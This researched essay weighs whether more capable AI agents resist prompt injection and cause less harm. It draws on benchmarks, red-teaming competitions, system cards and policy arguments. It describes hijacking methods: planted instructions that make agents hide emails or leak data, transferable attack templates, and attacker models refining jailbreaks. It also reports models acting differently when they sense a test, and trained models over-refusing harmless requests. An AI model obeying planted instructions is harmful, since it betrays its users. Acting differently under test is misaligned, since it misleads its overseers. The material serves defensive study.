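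Operating systems can't offer a complete solution to prompt injection, because a language model can't separate data from instructions the way a processor can. Pirch's group therefore wants software outside the model to track untrusted text and check each action. Another weakness is that people tire of permission requests and approve too much, as they do on mobile phones.

The study gives some direct support to the view that access matters more than the model. Its main tests used a single open-weight model, so the researchers repeated the IronClaw attacks with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most still worked, though some needed rewording and one failed against GPT-5.5. The researchers tested recommended settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries, so the results show that these attacks can work but not how often they do.

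### Safety beyond the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to society as a whole. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, or ability to affect the world, and recommend limiting its power through methods such as least privilege.

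Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. A persuasive email to a bank's customers may be marketing or fraud, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Blocking all such requests would stop a lot of honest work, and a fraudster could get around a narrower block by describing the job as marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place more trust in defences closer to the harm, such as email filters. In Dana's fraud, the bank's payment checks could protect the victims even if her assistant had carried out all her requests.

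Their broader policy is resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can predict precisely. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because that would create single points of failure. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

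Resilience works best when harms are small enough for people to survive and learn from. A bank, for example, can improve its checks after the first hundred frauds. Bengio's group fear an unrecoverable catastrophe, so in their view the lessons from failures may come too late. The disagreement is partly about access, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would give a poorly controlled system enough power to cause such a catastrophe.

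### When permissions follow competence

Even if permissions determine the damage, competence still raises the risk when people give better agents more access, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. People also tend to loosen restrictions because they make agents less useful. OpenAI's head of security describes Lockdown Mode as suitable for people at elevated risk, not for everyone. Willison himself has said he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he worries about the danger.

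Defenders of the access view can reply that people choose which permissions to grant, and can inspect and reverse those choices. Dana can't know how likely a stranger is to fool her assistant, but she can check whether it can send money and quickly turn that ability off. Permissions also grow for reasons other than competence. OpenClaw became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within months, and Pirch and colleagues attribute its rapid adoption to convenience and easy setup. Narayanan and Kapoor add that businesses have their own reasons to keep control, because poorly controlled agents make too many expensive mistakes.

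Greater competence might even make it easier to restrict agents. If the strongest models lose less of their usefulness under CaMeL, a firm that upgrades its model could tighten the agent's limits and still get more work done than before. But firms may not do so, because the upgrade also makes wider access more tempting. None of these arguments includes data on how permissions change after an upgrade. The reply gives good reason to think that limiting access would reduce harm, but much less reason to expect people to keep the limits in place as their agents improve.

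## The view that better models also bring more safety

Strict limits protect Dana, the printer, even after a stranger has tricked her assistant, but a better model might not fall for the trick at all. This is the first of three claims about how progress in AI could bring more safety. OpenAI and some of its researchers hope that more capable models will understand people's intentions better and recognise deception more often. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors argue that defenders can use the same models as attackers. They also want people to judge malicious use by its marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could do without it. Someone can accept one of these claims without the others, and none of them rules out the other views. Kapoor, for example, also recommends limiting what AI systems have the power to do.

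### Does more reasoning defeat more attacks?

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it looks for safety methods that work better as models become more capable. It believes greater intelligence can help keep AI aligned, but adds that this is "not yet proven". In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The forum essay *Alignment will happen by default* goes further and predicts that growing capability will end jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules.

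Barak helped run the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and longer working takes more computing power, or inference-time compute. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and attacked them at each level. They did not train the models against these attacks, so any improvement came from the extra reasoning.

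In the simplest test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with examples of wrong answers. In another, a second model rewrote the attack after each failure, up to 25 times. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the target model's reasoning grew longer.

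In another test, closer to Dana's situation, the model looked up a fact on a web page that also contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. Forty people tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between were about equally hard.

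Zaremba and colleagues list several exceptions:

- **Ambiguous requests.** Extra reasoning hardly helped when the attacker removed the obvious bad intent from a harmful request. The reworded request might not break any rule, so the model had nothing to detect.
- **Too little reasoning.** Some prompts made the model cut its reasoning short, which left o1-mini in particular easier to attack.
- **Wasted reasoning.** Attacks succeeded more often than usual in the runs with the very longest reasoning, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.
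- **Images.** Reasoning helped less against pictures altered to mislead a model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that these still fooled OpenAI's model 39% of the time at the highest level shown, compared with 46% at first. In their own tests, extra reasoning helped mainly models that already had some resistance to such pictures.

A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. With almost no reasoning, the model couldn't work out how to multiply its answer by seven, as the attacker wanted. An agent may therefore need some competence before an attacker can hijack it.

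Zaremba's group lists four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. It must distinguish the parts of its input, somebody must have written rules for it, it must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Their study addresses only the last condition. In a blog post named after the paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Willison (2025) notes that the study therefore doesn't solve the main difficulty of prompt injection, which is that instructions and data are mixed.

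*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of 12 openly available models, found a similar pattern. When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that one model ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. However, longer reasoning made the planted material more likely to appear in the reasoning itself. One model kept it out of its reasoning about 90% of the time at the lowest limit but less than 20% at the highest. This could matter if outsiders can read the reasoning, or if an agent uses tools before it has finished thinking.

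### Teaching a model whom to obey

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, put the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's, then any text that comes back from tools. They needed two kinds of training example:

1. For instructions that fit together, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.
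2. For instructions that conflict, they had another model plant commands in web search results. They trained the first model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the commands.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better in all the main tests, some of which used kinds of attack that were not in its training. It did about as well as before on tests of general ability, but it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace's group had treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile, which would be too strict for an assistant that has to act on some of Omar's requests.

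Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use a more flexible rule with four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Start with *B₀*, the set of all possible responses. Let *Cᵢ* be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Then, going down the ranks:

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* ∩ *Cᵢ* if the two sets have any response in common; otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁*

Instructions at each rank can therefore narrow the model's choices but can't overrule a higher rank. Suppose the system forbids sending mail to strangers and Dana asks for a meeting with Omar. If Omar replies "Tuesday is best," that narrows the choice to Tuesday. If a stranger writes "forward the inbox to me," the model should ignore the request because the system forbids it. The rule has a gap, though, because a stranger's request to add a link to the invitation counts as compatible unless a higher instruction forbids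 links.

To train GPT-5-Mini on this rule, Guo's group had an attacking model write, test and improve conflicting messages. A simple program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-ranking instruction, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when it had. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bonus for success. They beat the original model on 36.2% of their tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. A second check on the model's output reduced the trained model's figure to 7.1%.

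The size of the improvement depended heavily on the test. On OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, the model's resistance rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public test it rose only from 88% to 91%.

### Capability or training?

GPT-5-Mini's scores in science and mathematics hardly changed during this training, so its better resistance came from the training rather than from greater general ability. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) helps to explain how resistance and general ability can change independently. Following an instruction well is a different skill from deciding which of two conflicting instructions to obey, so a model that follows instructions well may still follow the wrong one.

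Making a model larger does not reliably protect it from attacks. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, attacked small language models that classified text, for example as spam or not spam. Larger models resisted slightly better on average, but chance differences in training could matter more than doubling the size. When the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks, the larger ones learned faster and ended up more resistant. The models were tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that capability makes safety training more effective but does not replace it.

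The OpenAI reasoning study complicates this conclusion, since extra reasoning helped without training against the attacks. But its models had already had general safety training, and a model can hardly work out a rule it was never given. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes a method that trains a model to reason about the text of its safety rules, so that it can recall the relevant rule when it receives a request.

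For Dana, a higher score in mathematics or programming is therefore weak evidence that a new model will resist a malicious email. She would need to know how the developer trained it and how it did when people attacked it.

A lower success rate doesn't guarantee less harm. In Guo's test, the success rate of individual attempts fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, but attackers who made about four times as many attempts would succeed as often as before. Wider access would also make each success more harmful.

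### The same models for defence

The claim about defenders doesn't depend on models behaving well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that searches for security flaws. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same search first and fix what they find. They also have better access to their own systems, so a tool that analyses huge amounts of data quickly should help them more than it helps attackers.

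The argument assumes, as Kapoor's group acknowledge, that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they spend money on using them, and that the balance between the two sides does not shift greatly as models improve. None of this happens automatically. Defenders got Mythos Preview first only because Anthropic restricted it, and a firm as small as Dana's may have nobody to install the fixes that better tools make possible.

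### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues ask how much harm a model adds compared with older tools or other models, because criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models existed. They wrote about open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but their six-step method can apply to other AI systems. One of their examples is Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to each victim.

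| Step | What to find out | What Hazell's study covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources? | Clear: criminals with little skill have a model write the emails |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens already? | Partly: examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the total harm |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops the harm? | Little on how well email services and operating systems block such emails |
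| 4. Marginal risk | What does the model add? | No evidence that its emails get past those defences |
| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders adapt? | Partly: AI-based detection, but not whether anyone needs it |
| 6. Assumptions | What could make the analysis wrong? | No discussion, for example, of whether writing emails was already cheap |

Because of these gaps, this study couldn't establish how much the model added, but that doesn't prove the threat is small. Kapoor's group found similar gaps in five of the six other studies they examined. Their framework doesn't always favour releasing a model. The group judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws but considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

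Later experiments fill in part of the fourth step. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on a link in emails by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails made with a human-designed method. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. The two experiments had different designs, so the figures don't measure the exact rate of progress. But anyone still relying on the 2023 comparison in December 2024 would have underestimated the models.

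The marginal risk also depends on the criminal. An automated email is no more persuasive than one an expert writes by hand, but a criminal who previously sent ordinary scams gains 42 percentage points in click rate, at almost no cost per email. Volume can matter even more than persuasiveness. If an expert writes 20 emails a day with a 54% click rate, about 11 people click. A program that sends 2,000 emails with a click rate of only 10% gets 200 clicks.

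These experiments can't show how much money people would lose, because a click doesn't always lead to theft and a bank may still stop the payment. The researchers who ran the 2024 experiment think language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. Kapoor's group expected defenders to benefit more when it comes to software flaws. Both could be right, because a software company can fix a flaw for all its users at once, while phishing exploits weaknesses in human judgement that a software update can't fix.

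Estimates of a model's marginal risk also depend on what analysts compare it with. If they compare each new model only with the one before, every release may seem to add little even as the total risk becomes large. A model with weak safeguards can also make the next model's marginal risk look small, because criminals can already use the weaker one. In FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave warned that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model".

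*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, but finds that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. It adds that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because users can later retrain an open model and weaken its protections. It therefore proposes deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new evaluation.

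### Four disputed questions

The three views of competence and risk lead to different expectations about four questions. The last is partly a policy choice, but it depends on whether a model's abilities or an agent's access better predicts harm.

| Question | Risk grows with competence | Risk depends mainly on access | Better models also bring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hijacking:** are more capable agents harder to hijack? | Perhaps, but a hijacked agent can do more for the attacker | Not reliably enough to depend on | Yes, because they recognise more tricks |
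| **Failures:** do they become rare fast enough to make up for the greater harm each can do? | Not unless safeguards improve quickly enough | It depends on what the agent can reach | They become rarer, though Barak doubts that this has been enough |
| **Attackers and defenders:** who gains more from better agents? | Attackers may gain a great deal | It depends largely on defences outside the model | Defenders, if they keep better access and use it |
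| **Basis for safeguards:** what should decide how strict they are? | What the model can do | What the agent may read, change and contact | For malicious use, the harm it adds to what existing tools allow |

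## Are more capable agents harder to hijack?

In 2024, researchers found that more capable models were easier to hijack, partly because weaker models often couldn't do what an attacker wanted. In tests from 2026, however, a company's more capable models usually resisted prompt injection better than its weaker ones, though there were large exceptions. Capability was a poor predictor of resistance across models from different companies.

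### Too clumsy to obey an attacker

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 tasks for users, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for attackers, such as sending a colleague a phishing link. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. In each case, the software plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read, then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted.

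The researchers tried one standard attack on ten models. Models that completed more of the users' tasks tended to complete more of the attackers' goals too. A weak model might accept the planted instructions and then fail to carry them out. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, had this trouble with harder goals, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and also emailing out the user's personal details. It often did one of the two but never both.

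An attack success rate therefore depends on both whether the model follows an attacker's instructions and whether it can carry them out. A low rate may mean that the model resists attacks or that it lacks the ability to complete them, and AgentDojo's headline figures don't separate the two. The pattern also had an early exception in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed the most ordinary tasks of any model and still offered a better balance of usefulness and security than GPT-4o.

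One of the most effective defences in the study restricted the agent's tools rather than relying on the model to resist attacks. Before the agent read any outside text, the model picked the tools that the user's request needed, and the harness withheld the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails could then read mail but not send it. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It could not help in 17% of the cases, where the user's task needed the same tools as the attacker's. Dana's meeting has the same problem, because an assistant that can invite Omar can also invite somebody else. CaMeL, a later defence by some of the same researchers, narrows this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from.

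The models tested in AgentDojo differed in size, training and maker, so the study couldn't show which of these mattered. Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI came closer to varying size alone in their experiments on small text classifiers, which suggested that size helps mainly by making safety training more effective.

### Competitions with cash prizes

A fixed attack is a weak test of an agent's security, because real attackers change their methods when one fails. The security firm Gray Swan pays members of the public to find new attacks. Zou and colleagues report that participants in its 2025 competition made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They found that a model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness.

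*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or controlled a screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks which emails are urgent, and the attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

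Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian's group compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found that attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher scores (r = −0.31). But the p-value was 0.3, so if capability and robustness were unrelated, 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

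Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones were harder to hijack. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Amazon's two Nova models showed the same pattern. Capability may explain this, because a company probably trains all its models on similar safety data, which would leave capability as one of the main differences between them. But a company may also put more safety work into its best model. The Claude models were also tested under different conditions, as the organisers ran Haiku with extended reasoning on and the other two with it off.

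Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A resistant model thus stops the easy attacks, but an attack that beats it will probably also work on most of its competitors.

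### What the competitors knew

The Arena gave attackers advantages that a stranger writing to Dana would not have. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could watch its response and try again. AgentDojo's results suggest how much such knowledge helps. The standard attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it named both the user and the model correctly and in 45.8% when it named neither. Guessing either name wrong cut the success rate to about 23%.

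Dziemian's group therefore calls its rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability during a single turn, meaning one request and the work that follows. The rates don't estimate how often criminals hijack agents in ordinary use. The permissive rules distort comparisons between models less, because all the models faced the same rules and the organisers hid their names from the competitors.

Other parts of the design lowered the figures. The total includes many exploratory attempts by people who were still learning. The concealment requirement also excluded hijackings that a user might have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment check. Counting harmful actions whether or not they were concealed raises Opus 4.5's rate from the headline 0.5% to about 2%. A criminal with a stock of proven attacks would also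 do better than the average competitor. In the rerun, the collected attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL.

### Eight combinations of model and harness

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole agents, including the software around the model. The researchers built working imitations of more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An automated attacker developed attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, refining each for up to ten rounds. The researchers kept attacks that worked and replayed them against eight other agents, using 1,998 tasks in which an outsider tries to hijack the agent. They measured usefulness separately, on 2,806 ordinary tasks.

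| Model | Harness | Successful hijackings | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agents SDK | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.7% | 80.5% |
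| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 55.7% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues describe robustness as mostly uncorrelated with usefulness. The agent that completed the largest number of ordinary tasks was the easiest to hijack, and the one that came second was the hardest. The correlation between usefulness and successful hijackings, calculated from the table, is about +0.27, in the opposite direction from the Arena's result. With only eight agents, neither the size nor the sign of the correlation means much.

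Comparisons within the table are more informative. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded half as often against GPT-5.5 as against the less capable GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.4 also did better than GPT-5.2. The problem seen in AgentDojo persists with GPT-OSS-120B, which went along with most attacks but often failed to complete them, so its 28.5% attack success rate understates how susceptible it was.

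The harness also mattered. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's harness to OpenClaw lowered the hijacking success rate from 46.7% to 35.6%, while performance on ordinary work fell by only two percentage points. But all 16 attacks in the study inspired by operating systems succeeded against OpenClaw, so a harness can do relatively well against one set of attacks and very badly against another. The comparison may also make OpenClaw look safer than it is, because the automated attacker had practised on an agent in OpenAI's harness.

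The success rate also depended on the route of the attack. With GPT-5.4, 83.3% of attacks through malicious add-on skills succeeded, compared with 22.2% of those through emails, web pages and similar material. Better resistance to hostile email would therefore not protect a user who installs a malicious add-on.

### When the attacker is also a model

Attackers can use AI to write their attacks, so an agent's capability may matter less than the gap between its capability and the attacker's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested this with more than 600 pairs of models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). One model in each pair tried to persuade the other to answer harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The researchers first removed the attacking models' safety training so that they would cooperate.

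Stronger models were better attackers, and they were also harder targets. Success fell sharply once the target's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, exceeded the attacker's. For the median target, the researchers fitted this relationship:

logit(*s*) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79

Here *s* is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds, *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). An attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 51% of requests against a target that scores 50%, and on about 9% against a target that scores 80%.

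If the same rule applied to hijacking, upgrades would make Dana's assistant safer only when it improved faster than the models available to criminals. An assistant that nobody upgraded would become easier to attack every year. Panfilov's group draws a similar conclusion about jailbreaks and recommends retesting existing systems whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model.

But the study tested jailbreaks, in which the request itself is harmful and a capable target can recognise it as such. An injected instruction may be ordinary, such as a request to invite one more guest, and wrong only because of who wrote it, so understanding it better doesn't necessarily help. Safety training could also outweigh the gap. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse. Later Llama models returned to the trend.

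According to Panfilov and colleagues, however, a 2025 version of FAR.AI's work found that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained by using it to train models to resist attacks.

### Claude models on four tests

The newest figures come from developers' system cards. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark developed from the Arena. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

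Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family give mixed support to the idea that more capable models are harder to hijack. Sol, the most capable version, was more robust than the other two, at 20.0% compared with 30.4% and 43.9%. But the previous generation's GPT-5.5 had already reached 20.8%, so the new generation brought almost no improvement. Anthropic published these comparisons itself and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the results as progress against particular kinds of attack but still considers complete prevention impossible.

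Anthropic also tested models against attackers who adapted their methods and against attacks written by professional testers. The table gives the results for models using extended reasoning without additional safeguards. The benchmark column shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, and the other columns show the share of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Injection benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Web browser |
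|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the clearest evidence that more capable models are not always harder to hijack. Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, yet Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack in the coding and browser tests. In the browser tests, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. General ability cannot explain Sonnet 5's greater resistance, so a difference in training is a more likely cause.

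Mythos 5's results also show that a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. A month later, nearly a third of the attempts in the browser test succeeded against it.

Extended reasoning had no consistent effect either. It lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. So OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning usually helps doesn't hold in every setting.

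Safeguards outside the model made a bigger difference than the choice of model. In the browser test, Anthropic added one system that inspects incoming material for planted instructions and another that can block dangerous actions. With both on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, attack success rates ranged from 8.0% to 13.8% against four models on their own, and from 1.4% to 2.4% with improved safeguards.

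The November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 raises a doubt about all such tests, because a model may behave differently when it detects one. In 43% of transcripts from a general audit, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. The audit didn't cover prompt injection specifically, but if a model is more suspicious of strange emails when it detects a test, the test will overstate its resistance.

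### From one attempt to a thousand

On the injection benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every attempt were independent, like separate rolls of a die, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

For 15 attempts this comes to 3.0%, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, since even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

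The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to attack successfully and each attempt on the remaining one had a 5.6% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt across all 28 would still be 0.2%. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 58% on the weak scenario and zero on the others, which averages to about 2.1%. This is only an illustration, but Anthropic's computer use test had a similar result. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and every successful attack on Opus 5 was in a single scenario.

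The gap grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports how Claude Opus 4.6 performed when controlling a screen. The table compares these and the newer figures with what we would expect if each attempt were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Reported |
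|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Now suppose an agent running Opus 5 reads 1,000 hostile documents. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of hijacking it, we would expect two hijackings on average and an 86% chance of at least one. In the illustration with one weak scenario, the agent would be hijacked about 56 times if its work resembled that scenario, and never if it resembled any of the others. Dana therefore can't tell from an average of 0.2% whether her own assistant is safe. She would need tests of the tasks it does, with the tools it has.

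Dana may never receive 1,000 hostile emails, and an attacker who sends that many to one person risks detection. An agent that screens job applications for a large company or reads web pages all day is more likely to encounter that many attacks. An attacker can also put one hostile page on the web and wait for 1,000 different agents to read it. Each user would then face a small risk, but the attacker could still expect a couple of victims.

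The benchmark used a selection of attacks already proven to work, so most hostile documents would probably succeed less often, though a skilled attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often. In Anthropic's coding test, attackers who had refined their methods on earlier models made 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios.

### The chance of a hijacking and the damage from one

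None of these rates measures damage. The Arena counted hiding a deadline from a user and planting a back door in a company's software as one success each. A model with a lower rate could still cause more harm if its hijackings were more serious. AgentDojo's results are somewhat reassuring, because attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing out a login code.

A more capable agent may refuse more attacks, but it may also do more damage when hijacked, because it can carry out more elaborate ones. AgentDojo's attackers had goals that took between one and twenty steps, and a weak agent would lose track partway through the longer ones. Some of DTap's attacks split a theft among several harmless-looking messages in different services, and only a fairly capable agent could find and combine the pieces to move the money.

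Access matters at least as much. If an upgrade from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduces the chance of a hijacking from 0.5% to 0.2% per hostile email, the expected damage falls by 60%, provided nothing else changes. If Dana responds to the upgrade by connecting an account where a hijacking would do more than two and a half times as much damage, the expected damage ends up higher than before the upgrade. An assistant that lacks one part of the lethal trifecta can't leak her data even when an attack succeeds.

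### Separating capability from safety training

Nearly every comparison so far changes several things at once. Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in general ability, safety training, and possibly much else that Anthropic hasn't published. Two of OpenAI's experiments each isolated a single factor. One gave the same models more time to reason, and the other trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source while its general ability stayed about the same. Neither shows whether a more capable model would resist hijacking better than a less capable one after identical safety training.

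To test whether more capable agents are harder to hijack, a developer could pretrain one design at, say, four sizes, then give copies of each size no safety training, a standard amount, or a standard amount plus training against prompt injection. All twelve models would run in the same harness with the same permissions. Attackers would get an equal budget to adapt their methods to each model, because reusing old attacks would make models look more secure if they differed from the ones the attacks were developed on.

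A fair test would need attackers' goals simple enough for the weakest model to complete, such as sending one message. Otherwise a model that tried to follow the attacker's instruction and failed would look resistant, as happened in AgentDojo. Testers should also record when a model begins to follow a planted instruction, even if it never finishes. They should count the ordinary tasks it completes as well, because a model that ignores every request in an email would appear very secure.

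If larger models resisted injection better at every level of training, capability itself would protect them. If they did so only after training against injection, capability would make that training work better, as FAR.AI's results with small models suggest. If resistance depended on the training and hardly at all on size, a buyer could ignore general ability and ask only how the developer had trained the model.

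The main obstacle is expense. Panfilov and colleagues decided against giving all their targets the same safety training because it would be too expensive and unlike real deployment. Outside researchers could build the grid with small open models, but the result might not hold for the largest ones. The companies that make the largest models already train models of several sizes and have the versions without safety training, which outsiders lack.

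## Do rarer failures make up for larger ones?

Agents can also do harm when nobody attacks them. As agents become more competent, total harm falls only if their failure rate drops fast enough to offset growth in their workload and in the harm each failure does.

### Reliability and the length of the task

Suppose an agent makes an error on a fraction *e* of its steps, and the steps are independent of one another. Its chance of completing *n* steps without any error is:

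(1 − *e*)ⁿ

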